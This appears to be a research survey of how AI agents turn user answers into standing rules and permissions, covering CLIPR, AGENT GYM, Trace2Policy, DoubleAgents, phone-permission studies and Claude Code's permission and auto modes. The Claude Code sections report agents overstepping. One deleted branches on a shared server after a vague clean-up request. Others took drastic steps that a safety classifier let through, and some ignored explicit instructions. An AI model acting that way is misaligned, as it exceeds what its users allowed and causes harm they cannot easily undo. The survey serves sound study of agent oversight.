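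In a second test, ARIA had to classify 13,101 contract clauses by type while a language model played the expert. The researchers changed the mix of clauses and the expert's answers over time. ARIA reached 63.6% accuracy with 2,000 questions, compared with 57.9% for the simpler method and 48.7% for GPT-4o alone. Its larger lead in this test may mean that dates and conflict checks help most when the rules change. But a simulated expert may be more consistent than a real one, and He and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken or inconsistent advice could seriously harm ARIA's performance.

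### Rules from a short conversation

Compliance experts apply a shared standard, whereas a shopping assistant has to learn what one person likes. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, which learns such preferences through conversation. CLIPR starts with about ten sample tasks, without the right answers, and works out which preferences will matter, such as whether the user likes cold drinks. It asks the user about these and then writes a short numbered list of rules.

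After that, CLIPR changes the rules only when they seem to be failing:

1. It makes decisions in batches, and the user accepts or rejects each one.
2. At regular intervals, it compares its latest accuracy with its average so far.
3. If accuracy has dropped unusually far, a language model judges whether the rules could be at fault and, if so, asks the user a question.
4. The model drafts new rules from the user's answer.
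5. CLIPR adopts the draft only if it would have done at least as well as the current rules on recent decisions.

The last step resembles the check against cornerstone cases in ripple-down rules, but CLIPR compares the drafts only on decisions it has made under the current rules, and it starts a new list of decisions after each revision. A later revision could therefore undo an earlier repair if no case of the relevant kind had come up in between.

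Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with eight alternatives on three sets of household tasks. A simulated user had fixed preferences, and several actions satisfied each request. The table shows the average accuracy of four language models with CLIPR and three of the alternatives.

| Method | Kitchen tasks | Tidying a house | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
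| CIPHER, which infers preferences from corrections | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| GATE, which keeps the conversation but writes no rules | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| No information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

The comparison with GATE suggests that written rules are more useful than a transcript of the same kind of conversation. However, CLIPR could also learn from later mistakes, which may account for some of its lead. CLIPR needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER, which keeps revising its description of the user. Many of CLIPR's rules also worked with a different model, so a user who switches assistants might be able to keep their rules.

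In a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, CLIPR asked each participant up to five questions and then handled 55 kitchen scenarios. It was right 84.0% of the time in scenarios like its examples, compared with 69.5% for GATE and 61.4% for CIPHER. In less familiar scenarios, its lead over GATE shrank to two points (87.3% against 85.3%) and was no longer statistically significant. All but one participant agreed that the rules represented their preferences.

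Hyk and Saisubramanian wanted to compare ways of storing preferences, so they held the preferences fixed across all three methods. This makes the comparison fairer, but it removes the inconsistency that a real assistant would face. CLIPR also assumes that preferences stay stable while it is in use.

A further experiment tested how CLIPR handles wrong answers. Whenever CLIPR asked a question, a simulated user contradicted its true preferences, and its answers were inconsistent with each other. Across the three sets of tasks, the check in step 5 rejected 25 of the 33 revisions the models proposed. Accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher with the check than without it.

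This is encouraging, but the simulated user misled CLIPR only when answering its questions. The verdicts on individual decisions, which CLIPR used to check each revision, were still correct. A careless shopper would get some of those verdicts wrong too, and the check would then reject revisions that corrected the mistakes, as can happen with carelessly judged cornerstone cases.

### Showing what a new rule would change

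CLIPR's check requires a verdict on each past decision. *AGENT GYM*, by a team at Google Cloud, describes a check that needs only a record of past cases. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT GYM*, designed it for agents that process business documents such as invoices. An expert explains in ordinary language what the agent got wrong, and a language model turns the explanation into a rule with precise conditions. A separate program then does the following:

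1. It checks that the rule has a valid format.
2. It checks that the rule covers the case the expert complained about. If not, the model broadens the conditions.
3. It applies the conditions to a sample of other cases and lists any that match. If the rule catches cases it shouldn't, the model adds conditions, such as a supplier's name or a range of amounts.

The program allows up to three rounds of changes. The expert then decides whether to approve the rule, and sees a warning if it still catches other cases. Because ordinary code runs these checks, the language model can't skip them.

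Suppose the shopping assistant drafts the rule "charges that a shop adds at checkout need no approval" after its user approves the grinder. If its records include the kettle with the $12-a-month protection plan, the check would bring up that order before the rule took effect. The user could then see that the rule was too broad without having to imagine a counterexample. Yan suggests something similar for permission settings, where an interface could show users examples of actions the agent would still ask about.

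The check can easily miss rare cases because it covers only a sample. The assistant could reduce this risk by always including subscriptions, large payments and other cases where a mistake would be expensive.

The other weakness is a bias towards narrow rules. The program counts every other matching case as a possible side effect, but the user wants the rule to cover some of those cases. A rule about the grinder's shipping should also cover the toaster's. If the model keeps adding conditions until the toaster no longer matches, the assistant will soon have to ask the same question again. Showing the matches to the user before narrowing the rule would help separate real side effects from cases the rule should cover.

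Omran and colleagues provide working software and an example that processes invoices, but no accuracy measurements. Their work shows that a developer can build such a check, but not how much the check improves a rulebook.

### As the rulebook grows

These systems differ in how they keep a growing rulebook manageable. PolicyBank allows at most one entry for each thing a tool can do, so a correction normally revises an existing entry instead of adding another. ARIA retrieves only the most relevant advice for each case. Omran and colleagues propose merging overlapping rules, moving reliable ones into the agent's permanent instructions, and asking an expert to review any that haven't applied for some time.

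The tests provide little evidence about whether an agent can follow hundreds of rules at once. Giving the agent all of PolicyBank's entries worked only slightly better than letting it look up the ones it needed, but the benchmark contained just four gaps. One of CLIPR's sample rulebooks has 12 rules. ARIA's store could grow much larger, but He and colleagues say the build-up of outdated or overly specific advice is an unsolved problem.

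How the agent edits its rulebook could matter as much as its length. Suppose an assistant has 50 rules and rewrites the whole list after every amendment. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of losing a particular condition, such as the cap on shipping, the chance that the condition survives 200 amendments is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

If the amendments are spread evenly and the assistant rewrites only the rule each one concerns, it rewrites each rule about four times. The condition then has a 0.99⁴, or about 96%, chance of surviving. The 1% figure is only an assumption, but the comparison favours editing one rule at a time. Storing the user's original words would also let the assistant restore a condition it had dropped.

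CLIPR's check would catch a lost condition only if a recent decision had depended on it. For example, a missing cap on shipping costs could go unnoticed until the next order with unusually expensive delivery. To catch missing conditions sooner, an assistant could compare the old and new versions of its rulebook line by line and ask the user about any condition that has disappeared.

### Hundreds of answers from one user

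Few research systems turn a user's answers into lasting rules. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions. Only three relied on asking the user to judge actions as they came up, and two of those, IsolateGPT and GAAP, saved the answers as policy for later requests. The proposals also contained little about letting users change a policy afterwards, though the commercial agents in the review generally allow it.

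In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) compared six permission assistants, testing each in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, but no design was best in every situation. The researchers conclude that designers have to allow for users who tire of answering.

No benchmark described here follows hundreds of amendments based on the answers of one tired, inconsistent user. A short test could miss the main danger, because bad rules accumulate slowly. Suppose a shopping assistant makes 25 amendments a month and bases 10% of them on careless answers, adding 2.5 bad rules a month. If the user notices and removes 5% of the existing bad rules each month, their number levels off when additions and removals balance:

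2.5 ÷ 0.05 = 50 bad rules

After one month the rulebook contains only two or three mistakes, but after a year it contains about 23 and the number is still rising. If the user caught 20% of them each month instead, the number would level off at about 12 or 13. Whether the rulebook improves or gets worse therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone finds the mistakes, which a test with immediate and correct feedback can't measure.

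Researchers could build a longer test from existing parts. A simulated user would have an intended rule known to the researchers, but would approve some unwanted purchases, contradict some earlier answers and occasionally change its mind, at rates taken from experiments with people. The agent would see only the user's answers. After every 50 amendments, the researchers would score the agent's decisions on a separate set of cases that included rare and expensive ones, counting needless questions and silent errors separately. They could then switch off random audits, checks against past cases and requests for reasons one at a time to see which ones keep the rulebook from drifting.

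## Studies of rule-learning systems in real use

Field studies can follow busy people while a system applies their rules, but they seldom establish what those people would have wanted in cases the system decided without asking. Research on mobile phones comes closest, because phones turned single answers into lasting rules years before AI agents did.

### One answer for every later request

Under ask-on-first-use, a phone asks its owner the first time an app requests something protected, such as the phone's location. It then applies the answer to every later request of that kind from the same app, so each answer works as a broad amendment.

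Phone owners' wishes often depend on the particular request. In an early field study of Android phones, participants wanted to block about a third of apps' requests for protected data. Their decisions depended mainly on whether the type of data worried them and whether they understood why the app needed it. That understanding can change from one request to the next. For example, someone may see why a map app needs their location while it is on the screen, but not why it checks again at night.

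Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, studied 131 people to find out how much such circumstances matter. Ask-on-first-use made the wrong decision 15.4% of the time, with an average of 12 prompts per person. The researchers also built a classifier that used each person's past decisions and the circumstances of the request, such as which app was on the screen. It was wrong 3.2% of the time with the same number of prompts, and 7.4% of the time with 8 prompts.

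In 1,000 requests, ask-on-first-use would therefore make about 154 errors, nearly all of them silent. The researchers could measure this only because they had people's decisions on requests that an ordinary phone would have handled without a prompt.

The classifier's success also suggests that most of the errors came from differences between requests that the first answer didn't cover. If people had answered at random from one day to the next, no classifier could have predicted their answers so well. The remedy was to add the missing circumstances to the rule, which took no extra questions.

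In a later field test, participants spent a week using phones with a built-in classifier as their main phones. The classifier matched their preferences 95% of the time, compared with 80% for ask-on-first-use. Both studies compared the phone's decisions with what people said at the time, which may differ from what they would have said after more thought.

Software practitioners also say that the permissions they grant coding agents depend on the circumstances. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more likely to grant a permission in an isolated environment, and 67.3% were less likely to grant one that didn't fit the task. A stored rule that records only the command omits both the environment and the task.

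Some systems let people inspect what their rules have done. In *Understanding and Capturing People's Privacy Policies in a People Finder Application*, Sadeh, Hong and colleagues (2008) developed tools that let people who share their location write rules about who may see it and then audit what the application had disclosed. They evaluated the tools in one laboratory study and three field studies. In slides about the project, Sadeh (2008) explains that people need such help because even experts are not very good at defining privacy rules, the rules change over time, and people poorly understand how others will use their information. A shopping assistant could offer a similar audit by listing the purchases it made without asking, each with the rule that allowed it.

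### Learning rules from auditors

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, describe a system that learned its rules from professional auditors at a large Chinese logistics company. The auditors approve or reject appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. Software recorded two of them at work on 555 cases, and language models turned the usable recordings into a rulebook of 62 rules. The system then improved the rules in rounds:

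1. It applies the rules to a batch of cases and compares the results with the auditors' decisions.
2. It classifies each error as a missing rule, a wrong rule or a conflict between rules.
3. It groups errors that have the same cause and writes one patch for each group.
4. It reruns earlier cases and undoes the patches if accuracy falls too far.

Grouping means fewer amendments, and so fewer chances to break something. PolicyBank also revises its rules after feedback, but the corrections in this study came from people doing their normal jobs.

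The last step catches only some of the damage a patch can do. In the automated version, the system reran only the 15 cases from the previous round and undid the patches if accuracy fell by more than 2%. Each case accounts for 6.7 percentage points of accuracy, so any net loss causes the patches to be undone, but a patch that breaks one case and repairs another gets through. A batch this small can also miss rare errors. If a patch causes errors in 2% of cases, there is a 74% chance that none of them will be in the batch.

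Zha and colleagues switched this check off in the automated version they chose for deployment, although they describe it in an appendix as always on during refinement. In their comparison, the check made no difference to approve-or-reject accuracy and lowered accuracy in assigning categories to cases by about 5 points.

Before automating the process, people ran eight rounds by hand, with 10 to 20 new cases in each. Accuracy fell from 90% in the fourth round to 70% in the fifth, then returned to 90% in the sixth. The researchers traced part of the drop to a rule from the third round that rejected an appeal whenever the company's software showed a code for shared liability. The software shows the current code, which a reviewer might have just changed while handling the appeal. Under the new rule, the system relied on the words reviewers used to describe their actions.

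Small batches also explain part of the drop. A rulebook with a constant accuracy of 85%, about the average over the eight rounds, would make at least six errors in 7% of 20-case batches. The faulty rule is better evidence than the percentages. It overgeneralised from an earlier error, and the problem did not show up in the fourth round.

A test on legal questions followed a similar course. Language models had to decide whether a statement was hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. After a first round of amendments, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised more hearsay, but its score on statements offered for other purposes fell from 13 out of 14 to 7. A second round raised that score to 14. The researchers used some errors from the test cases to write the amendments, so the final score is probably too high.

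At the logistics company, an experienced practitioner also replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree, without checking it against past cases. The tree averaged 66.8% accuracy on the validation cases, compared with 78.9% for the refined rules.

### Was the rulebook better than approving everything?

A person amended the rules daily over 22 days and built them into an ordinary computer program for everyday use. Zha and colleagues tested the program on three sets of cases, which total the 3,349 they report for the deployment.

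| Cases | Number | Program's accuracy | Accuracy if it approved everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the rules | 993 | 79.6% | 74.6% |
| Collected just before the 22 days | 1,462 | 77.3% | 76.6% |
| From a recent week | 894 | 76.8% | 74.6% |

The second set is the fairest test, because the person amending the rules had studied errors in the other two. The program made about 332 errors on it, only ten fewer than a program that approved every appeal would have made. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 75.3% to 79.3%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

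Accuracy alone does not show how the rules changed the decisions. The auditors rejected about 342 of those 1,462 appeals, and the program rejected roughly 99 of these. It also rejected about 88 appeals that the auditors had approved. According to a comment in the program's code, wrong rejections are preferable because staff can reconsider them, whereas an approval is irreversible. If a wrong approval counts three times as much as a wrong rejection, the program's weighted error total is about 20% lower than it would be if every appeal were approved. With equal weights, it is only 3% lower.

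The program approves an appeal by default when its rules don't settle the case. When the researchers sent these cases to a language model instead, accuracy fell by 1.0, 2.9 and 4.3 points on the three sets because the model rejected too many appeals. They didn't test leaving these cases entirely to the auditors, which would have been closer to escalation.

Written rules can also make a capable model worse. On a separate set of 139 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 82.7% of the time without any rules and 74.1% with the first rulebook. Human amendments raised that to 77.2% and automated ones to 80.6%, both still below the score without rules. Zha and colleagues suggest that strong models follow explicit rules even when they would do better without them. But rules helped on the 993 development cases, where the same model scored 43.8% without rules and 69.8% with the refined ones.

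All these figures measure agreement with the auditors, who saw the system's recommendation before deciding. If the auditors tended to go along with it, the true accuracy is lower. Zha and colleagues call this their most important caveat for anyone who uses such decisions to evaluate a system, and propose a test in which auditors decide without seeing the recommendation. They also call their check of live decisions preliminary because it covered only 5 cases.

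The auditors reviewed every case, so the system received corrections even when it was confident. Zha and colleagues expect that high-confidence cases could gradually skip this review, but their own results are evidence against relying on the program's confidence. On the 139 cases, it was highly confident in 70% of its correct decisions and 64% of its wrong ones. If auditors had skipped the high-confidence cases, they would have missed 23 of the 36 errors.

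The project also shows that a team can easily misread its progress when it changes test sets. Measured accuracy fell from 81.1% to 77.3% as the team switched from one test set to another, but the decline disappeared when the researchers tested every version on the same cases. Switching to an easier test set could also hide real drift.

### From a Zoom request to a rule about Zoom

DoubleAgents, the seminar-scheduling system by Long and colleagues, is closer to the full loop because it stops and asks the organiser. The organiser starts with six general rules, such as not contacting someone again after three unanswered emails. The system proposes a plan, drafts emails for approval and compares each reply with the rules.

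In the researchers' example, a professor asks to speak over Zoom, which no rule covers. The system gives the organiser a choice between confirming that Zoom is available and insisting on a visit, and the organiser types, "Zoom is allowed." The system then drafts a reply and adds a rule that allows Zoom when speakers request it. If a PhD student later makes the same request, the system will apply this rule without consulting the organiser.

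The answer doesn't show whether the organiser meant it to apply to every speaker. They may have made an exception for a sought-after professor and still want students to come in person. In another version of the example, the organiser prefers a visit because the audience could be large. If the resulting rule is only that remote talks are not preferred, it will also apply to a seminar with six people. Organisers can read and edit every rule, but they have to notice the problem first.

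DoubleAgents learns from edits more conservatively. When an organiser changes a plan or an email, a language model records what changed and when, with instructions not to infer why. This makes the system less likely to turn one edit into a general preference.

Long and colleagues tested the edge-case detector on 100 replies from imaginary speakers. It was right 93% of the time with both examples and the current rules, 88% with only the examples, and 79% with neither. This is good evidence that an agent needs to see its rules to judge what they cover.

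The 93% figure is weaker evidence about silent errors. The researchers started with 20 situations, half of them edge cases, and had a language model write five versions of each, so the replies were less varied than if they had come from 100 separate situations. They also didn't report missed edge cases and needless questions separately, so the system could have silently mishandled anywhere from none of the 50 edge cases it should have raised (if all seven errors were needless questions) to 14% of them (if all seven were missed edge cases).

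The system also has to select the rules that apply to each situation. On 30 situations from the user study, it scored 0.70 on a scale that penalises both missed and irrelevant rules, where 1 is perfect. The agent can therefore fail to use a suitable rule that an organiser already has on file.

### Growing comfort with the agent

Long and colleagues then asked ten people to schedule four simulated speakers on each of two consecutive days. The system carried over each person's rules and edits from the first day. Participants rated their experience on seven-point scales:

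| What participants rated | Earlier | After the second day |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with the system drafting emails | About 5.7 | Nearly 6.8 |
| Comfort with it drafting and sending emails | About 3 | About 4.3 |
| Reliance on the system | 4.90 | 5.75 |
| How well it matched their values | 5.50 | 6.12 |
| Effort | 3.20 | 1.88 |

For the two comfort ratings, "earlier" means before participants used the system, and for the others it means after the first day. Comfort with letting the system send clarification emails on its own barely changed. One participant explained that such emails usually aren't covered by the plan or the rules.

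The study had no comparison group, so participants may just have become used to the software. It also didn't measure whether the rules matched what they wanted. The researchers could have shown each participant some new situations, asked for a verdict and compared it with the rulebook's. Without that step, rising comfort could mean that the rules had improved or that people had stopped looking for mistakes. One participant said they now skimmed other parts of the system because it flagged uncertain cases. Skimming is sensible if the detector misses very little, but it gives people less chance to catch its misses.

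Two PhD students then used DoubleAgents to organise three real events over 7, 4 and 12 days, inviting 27 speakers in total. Each spent at least two hours beforehand adjusting the rules in simulations based on real invitees, and approved every action once the system was sending real emails. Both found it useful. They kept changing the rules and the tone of the emails as unexpected situations arose, and one thought more simulation was needed because "real life is super complex."

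These deployments show that people can use the loop for real work that has social consequences. The published results don't include how many edge cases the system missed or how many new rules the organisers later reversed. Since the organisers approved every action, the deployments also don't show what would have happened if the rules had run unsupervised.

### Standing permissions in Claude Code

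Far more people use Claude Code than any of these research systems. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The figures may cover different users and periods, so they don't establish a trend.

A 97% approval rate could mean that 3% of requests were unwanted and careful users refused them all. But if users caught unwanted requests only as often as the 1,053 testers caught dangerous commands, and never refused a wanted one, the same approval rate would mean that about 22% of requests were unwanted.

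Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Without those prompts, an agent gets no answers it can use to improve its rules.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow general-purpose programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all users, which would mean nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of users with rules, which would mean almost half did. Either way, broad permissions are common in ordinary use as well as in laboratory tests.

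Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, suspends the broadest of these rules and keeps the narrower ones. This limits the damage from a careless amendment, but the classifier can make a similar mistake. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, the user had approved a similar action earlier, or had asked for a general clean-up without mentioning the drastic step the agent took.

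This is overgeneralisation in reading. Anthropic tried to correct it by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Serious harm can therefore occur even when a person approves each step. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference auto mode caused, because users chose their own mode and people who approve actions manually may do riskier work.

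### The failures that users report

Anthropic's internal records describe a case in which an employee asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent deleted copies on a shared server, although the employee may have meant only those on their own computer. Taking a consequential step without asking is called under-escalation. The opposite, over-escalation, is asking when the agent should have gone ahead.

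Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for under-escalation and over-escalation in 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing to carry out work as the user expected. Of these, 276 (4.2%) involved under-escalation and 81 (1.2%) involved over-escalation. Another 7.5% involved agents doing work outside the task, and 13.0% involved agents ignoring an explicit instruction. When the researchers checked the model's labels against their own, 95% were correct on average, but the model had missed about a third of the failures.

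These are shares of complaints, so they don't show that agents ask too little three times as often as they ask too much. People may not bother to post about a needless question, and they can't post about a missing one unless they notice what the agent did. Mittal and colleagues used the posts to identify kinds of failure, and they warn against using the posts to estimate how common each kind is.

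They then showed written examples to 73 experienced users, with 14 to 17 people rating each type of failure. How often people had experienced a type was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Before seeing the examples, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure of this kind, and together they mentioned just 14 of the 23 types, though every type was familiar to at least one participant.

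The types that people considered most serious tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice. Under-escalation was among these, while over-escalation was one of the three they rated least serious. An agent that adjusts its rules in response to complaints would therefore receive complaints about needless questions more reliably than about silent errors, and could learn to ask less when it should ask more.

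### Verdicts on the cases nobody asked about

A log of approvals and complaints is almost no help in estimating how often the user disagrees with the system's decisions. Suppose a shopping assistant makes 900 purchases without asking, and the user complains about two of them, with good reason both times. The log would look the same whether those two were the only errors or the assistant had made 200 and the user had overlooked the other 198. Logging ten times as many purchases would not help, because the log would still not include the user's opinion of the ones they didn't comment on.

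Even a small random audit is more informative. If the user reviews 100 randomly chosen purchases that the assistant made without asking and rejects three, the error rate for all such purchases is probably between about 0.6% and 8.5%. Repeating the audit after a few months of amendments would reveal any large change in that rate, but detecting a rise from 3% to 4% would take thousands of verdicts.

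How the user gives those verdicts matters as much as how many there are. Zha and colleagues' auditors gave a verdict on every case but saw the recommendation first, and the participants in the phone studies answered while doing other things. For a better test, the assistant could hide its decision, show the full price and terms, and let the user take their time.
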